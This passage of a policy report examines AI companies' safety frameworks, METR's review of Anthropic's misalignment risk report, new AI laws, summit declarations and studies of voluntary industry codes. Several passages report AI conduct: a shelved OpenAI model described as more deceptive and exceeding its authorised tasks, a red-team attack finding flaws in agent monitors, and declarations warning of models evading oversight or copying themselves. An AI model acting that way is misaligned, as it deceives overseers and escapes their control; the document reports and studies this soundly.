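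Two companies loosened their wording while the researchers were working. One version of Google DeepMind's framework defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version compared the pace with "historical rates" instead. The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to justify a release by pointing out that rivals' models were nearly as risky. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

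xAI's revision had worse timing. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and in August it published a final framework without them. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing them. xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody. But this was the document it had produced to meet the Seoul deadline, and when a model crossed the line the company removed the line.

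Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes at either company. If they are right, the changes conflict with the Seoul promise to give reasons, one of the few that an outsider can easily check.

Loose wording can be justified because tests for dangerous abilities are still crude, and a company that fixes a precise threshold too early may measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors keep using weaker safeguards. But if every company measures its risk against its rivals' models, each company that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to a company's own staff than to outsiders trying to hold the company to account.

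### Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy

Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times. The revisions include both the clearest example of a framework imposing a burden on a company and the best-known example of a company weakening its commitments.

In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for help with weapons such as biological ones. As a precaution, it turned on its next level of protection, with stronger security for the model's weights and stronger defences against users who try to trick the model into giving forbidden answers. The policy seems to have prompted these measures. No law required them, few people outside the company could have known that the threshold was near, and the defences make a product more expensive to run and more likely to refuse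 legitimate questions. But the policy did not fully constrain Anthropic, which had narrowed the security standard about a week before the release so that it no longer required protection against the company's most sophisticated insiders.

The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3 removed Anthropic's promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic argued that one company stopping while the others continue does not make the world safer. METR's policy director worried that giving up clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", with risk rising gradually and no single moment at which anyone has to stop. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

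Anthropic's old promise was weaker than its reputation suggested. The previous version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to create the same danger anyway. The Institute's Index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as also having weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' conduct.

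Anthropic did publish long and detailed reasons, as the Seoul text requires. In exchange, it now issues a risk report every three to six months that sets out the dangers of its models and why it decided to continue. Outsiders review parts of these reports. A regular document that outsiders read may be worth more than a promise to pause that a company will abandon under pressure, and some of Anthropic's critics underrate this. Still, the company gave up the promise at about the time it was becoming harder to keep, as one would expect if the text could not constrain it.

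In the same month, Anthropic risked billions of dollars by refusing to drop its two limits on military use. A customer had accepted those limits as terms of supply, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy without anyone else's agreement.

### A shelved model and a six-week delay

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that this support depended on other companies stopping at the same time, on terms everyone could verify, and none of the three companies offered to pause first. In the autumn, two of them nevertheless held something back on their own.

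In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

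Giving up a launch in a very competitive market was a real sacrifice for a leading developer, but the decision is harder to attribute to OpenAI's framework. The version in force that June focused on dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, and OpenAI has not tied the decision to any of the framework's capability thresholds. The company may have applied an internal standard that is not in the public text.

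California law had required OpenAI since January to follow its published framework, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of its size. Public pressure is a more likely explanation. The news came a week after 21 governments had called for control of frontier models and a day before six companies signed the White House accord, a bad time to launch a deceptive model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. All three gave OpenAI reason to act as it did, so this case is not enough to establish which was decisive.

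The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that the company kept to the standard the first time it was inconvenient. However, a company that shelves a release can still use the model internally. OpenAI has disclosed that it completed some external testing of earlier models only after its own staff had used them widely for a period.

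Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

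Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to pause alone, and the company had removed its promise to do so nine months earlier. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and no law required it. Outside criticism may have contributed, since METR had found fault with the company's safety case six weeks before. But the simplest explanation is that the company's leaders thought the delay was right and that they could absorb it. This slightly weakens the case that written promises constrain developers, because Anthropic paused even though it no longer promised to.

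The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a fifteenth of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model with uncertain assumptions. It leaves out the benefit Anthropic hoped for, which was to start training with better security, and any effect on competitors, who can now see that a company can wait six weeks and survive. Still, if the figure is roughly right, a pause by one company delays dangerous capabilities very little, as Anthropic had said when it deleted the promise.

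### What METR's review added

In all of these cases the public depends on the company's own account of its tests, though some frameworks provide for outsiders to check it. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic, in the version that SaferAI scored, promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and sent the results to the right people, but does not have to assess whether the tests were any good.

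METR does ask that in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026 it published an assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Two weeks later it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

The most informative review, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 20 October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate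 for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The review adds that the risk may not stay low as the models improve, even if Anthropic keeps doing everything it does now. That warning matters more than the current risk level for a company about to train a more capable model.

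METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SaferAI and the researchers who scored the White House commitments could not have found this, because they worked only from what companies chose to publish. The unpublished evidence made the company look worse in this case, although studies based only on published material might be expected to err on the harsh side.

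METR is only partly independent of Anthropic, because it helped develop the original policy and depends on the company for access. It also cannot order anyone to change anything. The Future of Life Institute complains more generally that almost no company obtains an independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer payment to some of their external testers. Yet METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic using evidence the company gave it, and few other episodes in the history of voluntary AI texts come as close to a real audit.

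### From pledge to law

The Seoul commitments may have had their largest effect through legislation. While companies were still revising their safety frameworks, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union took up the idea and made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The act also bars retaliation against staff who report serious dangers. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must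 publish its reasons within 30 days, which makes the Seoul promise to explain revisions a legal duty.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as California's law but is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

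The EU's AI Act places binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers them one way to show that they comply, and companies that do not sign must prove their compliance by other means. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to this group of models. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that no existing model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it. They must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

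Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Mistral signed even though it has not published the framework it was due to publish by February 2025 under the Seoul pledge. If any of its models count as posing systemic risk, it must now give the regulator a framework, which the public may not see.

After the pledge's deadline passed, the laws seem to have influenced companies more than the pledge did. As the dates set by the American and European laws approached, all five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks, even Meta, which had refused to sign the European code. However, the Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

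A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new laws. It uses the statutory figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion, while Anthropic's scaling policy covers more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. Stelling and colleagues considered the scaling policy of the time the more comprehensive of the two. Separating the documents makes legal sense, but it could leave a company's most ambitious promises in the one that no regulator enforces.

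SB 53 also misses most of the companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. It applies in full only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which probably excludes companies such as Inflection and 01.AI. So the law mainly binds companies that had already published safety frameworks. It changes the consequences of breaking their commitments, though the fine may matter less than how others use the law. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework.

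A lawsuit over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, invokes SB 53. Only California's attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, so a private plaintiff would have to use a breach to support another claim, such as negligence or unfair competition. If judges accept that kind of argument, violating its framework could cost a developer far more than $1 million, and courts would be the first outside the companies to seriously interpret phrases like "as appropriate" in these frameworks.

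## Government declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The Seoul summit where companies made their safety commitments was the second in a series. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and issued declarations each time. According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. About three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one, but the New Delhi text no longer mentioned those threats.

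### What governments signed

Every country attending the first summit agreed to its declaration, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

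The Bletchley Declaration was stronger in describing AI's risks than in demanding action on them. Governments resolved to study the risks together and to write policies suited to their own circumstances. They declared that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangers, but set them no deadlines.

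Governments were more specific in Seoul. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a short declaration and an annex on safety research, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks by helping terrorists or other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

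The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit in France. This is the closest any of the declarations comes to a promise with a deadline. China, Brazil and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley text but did not sign in Seoul. The Seoul texts give no reasons, and a government may be missing only because it sent no minister.

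The Paris Statement of February 2025 contains no proposals on thresholds. It is separate from the Paris Call, one of the four AI charters of autumn 2026. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft before the summit, noted that the proposals were missing and reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The one danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's risk to "information integrity", which includes problems such as deceptive content.

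The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The Law Gazette noted that the US government gave no official reason. An official from a signatory country told the Financial Times, in a story republished by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. That explanation would fit Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, where he said excessive regulation could kill the industry.

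The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. It denied following Washington. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, to which its objections should have applied even more strongly, since that text does not contain the word "governance" and has only a vague paragraph on security. The United States had changed its position in the meantime, which makes the government's explanation hard to accept in full.

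The New Delhi text has seven pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the nearest thing to a warning is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". That version contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk", "harm" or "safety".

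News reports gave different totals for New Delhi because governments kept joining and some reporters counted international organisations too. When India announced the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, supported it. The National therefore reported 86 countries, and Fortune (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That made 89 countries, the figure in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The ministry's list now has 90 countries and the same two organisations.

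### How officials settle the wording

The host government chooses the theme and circulates a draft, and officials from other countries negotiate the text before their leaders arrive. Governments don't vote on individual sentences, but any of them can refuse to sign because of a sentence it dislikes. A host that wants many signatories therefore has a reason to remove that sentence.

Hosts also have their own interests. The UK wanted to lead on safety. France and India wanted investment, and India used its summit to promote its ambition to catch up with the United States and China. India expects more than $200 billion in AI investment over two years, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*.

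A British draft of the Bletchley declaration, dated 16 October 2023, warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The final text mentions only unintended issues of control. The warning about catastrophic harm survived almost unchanged, although "most dangerous capabilities" became "most significant capabilities". Governments evidently found it easier to agree on how bad the outcome could be than on the idea that an AI system might pursue power. The drafts do not show who objected.

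An early draft of the Paris statement committed governments to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on earlier voluntary commitments, according to *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025). The final text used the word "note" instead, without promising any action, and dropped a reference to the network of AI safety institutes.

Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes how the working group they co-chaired, made up of 29 states, seven technology companies and other organisations, met for seven months to map the field of AI governance. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated four days before the summit closed, mentioned this mapping. The final version dropped that mention and,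 like a leaked January draft, took note of "efforts and discussions" in international forums instead.

The New Delhi text was essentially finished before the summit began. The European Commission gave notice on 15 January that it intended to join the discussions, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, EU members received the revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). That draft contains every substantive sentence of the final declaration, and the later changes corrected a few language errors, removed a blank for the number of countries and added the list of endorsers. The copy the Council sent for endorsement on 13 February, in *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), has the same substance.

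Nothing that ministers or company executives said in New Delhi therefore changed the text that governments endorsed. The 10 February draft was already a revision, however, so negotiators may have removed contested wording earlier. India spent the last days seeking signatories and delayed publication by a day. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained, "We are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026).

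### Whether breadth cost content

The four summits seem to show a simple trade-off in which support widened as the demands thinned.

| Summit | Endorsers | Notable absences | Strongest wording on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | none among those attending | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, 2024 | leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | China | a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight" |
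| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Nigeria and Türkiye, of the Bletchley countries | "potential security aspects" |

The first and last rows fit the claim well, but much of the growth came from inviting more countries. Bletchley was a small, invitation-only summit, and everyone there agreed to the text. Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris. Because nobody asked the other governments in 2023, the figure of 28 does not show how many would have accepted a warning about catastrophe that year.

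The Seoul ministers also made their text more specific than Bletchley's while keeping nearly as many signatories, though they lost China, which matters more to frontier AI than most other countries. The Paris statement is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it contained very little about dangerous AI, yet two of the governments most involved in AI safety did not sign it. A text that is weak on safety can still lose signatories over its other content, and the Paris statement also covered matters such as international governance, gender equality and sustainability, some of which the Trump administration disliked.

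Of the 28 countries that accepted Bletchley's language on catastrophic harm, 26 also endorsed New Delhi's declaration, which has no such language. The 26 included the United States and China. Since both had accepted the stronger wording at Bletchley, New Delhi's wide membership cannot by itself explain the change. A new US administration and a host with other priorities are at least as important. The danger had not gone away, because models had become much more capable in the meantime.

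Vague wording helped bring the United States back. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation in New Delhi, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," while the European Commission presented the same declaration as strengthening global AI governance. Both could endorse the text because it commits neither to much. The long list of signatories suggests that governments want to be part of the discussion, but it is weak evidence that they agree on what to do.

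### The institutes and the safety report

The summits' more lasting products were institutions, most of which did not depend on the wording of a declaration. The UK launched the first AI safety institute, a public body that tests frontier models and studies their risks, at the Bletchley summit. The UK funded the institute itself and built on a task force it had created earlier that year. The United States announced its own institute the same week. The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither institute. Japan and Singapore also had institutes by the time of the Seoul summit, according to India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

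The American institute still operates, although its government no longer supports the summits' safety agenda. Now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. These agreements bring the government closer to a developer's decisions than any of the declarations do. But they are voluntary, and the institute cannot order a company to hold back a model if it finds a problem.

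The agreements continue an approach that began at Bletchley in a smaller group, which did not include China. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on tests. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul annex, which sets out their "shared ambition to develop an international network" for safety research.

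The annex, as an agreement between governments, was more useful for the network than for the institutes themselves, because national bodies need some political approval to share test methods and information about models with foreign counterparts. But countries could join the network without signing the annex, and signing did not make them members. Kenya had not signed but was among the network's first members in November 2024, while Germany and Italy had signed but were not. A direct agreement between the institutes might have worked as well, although the summit gave their governments a deadline to agree.

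The International AI Safety Report also began outside the declaration. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK proposed in a separate paper that experts nominated by the participating countries should summarize the research each year. The declaration supports an international network of scientific research but does not mention a report. The UK commissioned the work and chose Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. In Seoul, ministers welcomed the plan to publish a final version before the Paris summit.

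The report came out on time, but the Paris organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Hersey reported that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages in Chinese. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report, but a second edition still appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report evidently depended more on a sponsor, an editor and government-backed experts than on repeated endorsements from leaders. The first summit probably made those experts much easier to recruit.

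The report now has a counterpart at the United Nations, where a 40-member scientific panel chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa presented its first report to governments in July 2026. In supporting the panel's creation, the Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment that the UN General Assembly had made in 2024. The panel also declined to make policy recommendations, so neither report directly pressures a developer to change a particular practice.

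### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The most prominent initiative in the New Delhi declaration is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework to promote access to the basic resources for AI, support innovation suited to local needs, and strengthen countries' own AI industries and research. The declaration presents affordable access as something all countries need to develop and use AI for their citizens.

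The 90 countries that endorsed the declaration only took note of the Charter, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that a document exists without accepting what it asks for. The declaration also sets no budget or review date for the Charter and does not list who should provide what. Follow-up should therefore be judged by whether governments or companies supply computing power, data or models that they would not otherwise have shared, rather than by further endorsements.

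Governments want such help. In consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, they were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The Charter's success therefore depends heavily on the US and Chinese governments, which both endorsed the declaration, but it does not oblige them to share anything.

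The United States and China have since pursued cooperation through their own forums. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" at a summit on technology supply chains. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues describe China's plan as an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

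## Voluntary codes in other industries: Responsible Care and the UN Global Compact

Responsible Care is a code of conduct for chemical companies, and the United Nations Global Compact is a set of principles that companies in any industry can endorse. Both have existed for decades, and many eligible companies did not join, so researchers have been able to compare members with similar non-members over several years. No study of an AI charter or similar document seems to have made this comparison. Wang and colleagues, for instance, scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments.

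### A code with a "velvet glove"

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations, found that they emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted.

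The chemical industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and to keep reducing their waste. Each company set its own targets, much as AI developers do in their safety frameworks, and assessed its own progress every year. A board member quoted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so at the time of the study.

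King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that US factories have had to file since 1987. Their data ran up to 1996 and covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

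Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. This selection effect is the opposite of the one critics of AI pledges usually suspect. If dirtier firms join, simply comparing members' and non-members' pollution levels makes even a harmless code look harmful. King and Lenox therefore compared how much firms improved each year, allowing for size, visibility and initial pollution.

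Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 than before, while members' was less than two points higher. Because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, someone studying only members could easily have credited the code with progress that other firms were making without it.

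Members might still have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture, so King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. In that comparison, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the method relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that the code slowed it.

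### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed selection more directly. When a company joins Responsible Care, all its plants become members, but each plant has its own pollution level. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force a company to clean up its plant there. Meeting the code then costs the company less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing else has changed there. Economists call an outside reason like this an instrument. If plants that became members for such reasons pollute less than similar plants that did not, the code is probably the cause.

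The instruments included the share of pollution at a company's other plants that fell under strict federal rules and the kinds of neighbourhoods those plants were in. Many firms had only one plant, so for the full sample the researchers used other predictors, such as whether the firm belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

The method assumes that the clean-up in New Jersey does not help the company's engineers reduce pollution in Louisiana, which is doubtful because companies share techniques between plants. But such sharing would make the code look more effective than it was, so it can't explain why the researchers found no benefit. They also acknowledge that no statistical test can prove an instrument valid.

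In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants, after allowing for factors such as size. Once the researchers corrected for dirtier companies being more likely to join, the gap shrank to 3–5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equivalent to about four years of the industry's average decline. Since the estimate changed so much between versions, the exact figure deserves little weight. But neither version supports the claim that the code reduced pollution. Even at the most favourable end of the early version's 95% confidence interval, the reduction was only 2%.

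Joining an environmental code could make a company pollute more, possibly because regulators put less pressure on members. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Membership therefore seems to have weakened the enforcement of existing rules.

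### Accidents, and the arrival of auditors

The code may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimate fell to 0.66.

The larger figure is hard to accept at face value because it implies that, without the code, members' plants would have had about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate of 1.12 at other plants. Members' actual rate was 1.59, which was still higher than that of other plants. The result was also significant only at the 10% level. Still, both methods point to some benefit.

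In a presentation of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why a code might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents expose a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent some of them by paying more attention. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment and may bring the company no profit. On this account, the code was useful because it reminded companies to do something already in their interest, but it required little sacrifice.

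Any safety advantage from Responsible Care did not last. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents from membership between 1995 and 2010. The early gains may have run out, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

By then the association had changed the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the programme's reply that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members also had to be certified by independent auditors every three years. Critics had wanted this remedy, and researchers could now test it by comparing members with non-members before and after the change.

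Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Some earlier papers cite a draft of the emissions study as evidence that certification worked, but the published version does not support that claim.

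The disappointing result may be due to what the auditors checked. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) points out that certification required companies to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not set a level of emissions. A plant could therefore have orderly procedures and still pollute heavily. The code may also have had less to add over time, because laws and regulations covered 13% of its original requirements in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

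### Cheap and costly improvements under the Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. To join, a company sends a letter from its chief executive supporting principles on human rights, labour and the environment (and, since 2004, against corruption). The company then reports on its progress every year, but nobody at the Compact verifies the reports. Until 2009 a company could go four years without submitting one before losing its membership. The Compact's founders expected companies to improve by learning from one another, and its director said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments".

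*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) tested whether learning was enough. It followed 2,950 listed US companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 joined the Compact, and measured their conduct with commercial ratings that record "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A company can earn a strength fairly cheaply, for example by starting a recycling programme or adopting a human rights policy, whether or not it achieves much. Concerns include hazardous waste, substantial emissions and labour abuses in the supply chain, which cost much more to fix. The paper cites earlier research in which the environmental concerns, but not the strengths, tracked companies' actual pollution.

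Before they joined, members already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. Berliner and Prakash therefore measured how each member's ratings changed after it joined, and subtracted the change at non-members over the same years. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between companies, but it assumes that members and non-members would otherwise have followed the same trend. To make that assumption more plausible, they also compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, and then with five from the same broad sector.

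Finally, they used as instruments the number or share of other companies in the same sector, in the United States and seven other countries, that had joined. The table gives the estimated effects of membership in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary between companies.

| Comparison | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
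| Non-members of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Similar non-members in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Instruments | +5.08 | +3.53 |

Members added inexpensive strengths, but their problems that were expensive to fix also grew. In the first comparison, the average member gained about one extra strength and half an extra concern. The instrumental-variable estimates are several times larger, which is a reason for caution. They assume that other companies' membership affects a company only by encouraging it to join. But if campaigners target a whole sector, its companies may join for protection just as their abuses become better known.

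Joining might also attract scrutiny, leading analysts to notice existing problems. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and still found more concerns among members, although their test could not control for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that members failed to make costly improvements is therefore stronger than the evidence that joining made them worse. The evidence also comes from only 42 large American companies.

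### Programmes with inspections or penalties

The best evidence that voluntary programmes work comes from those in which outsiders check compliance or a regulator can step in. Companies need an outside audit to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In a 2013 review, Vidovic and colleagues judged the studies by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic. Both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. However, King and colleagues found that certification was not associated with lower emissions.

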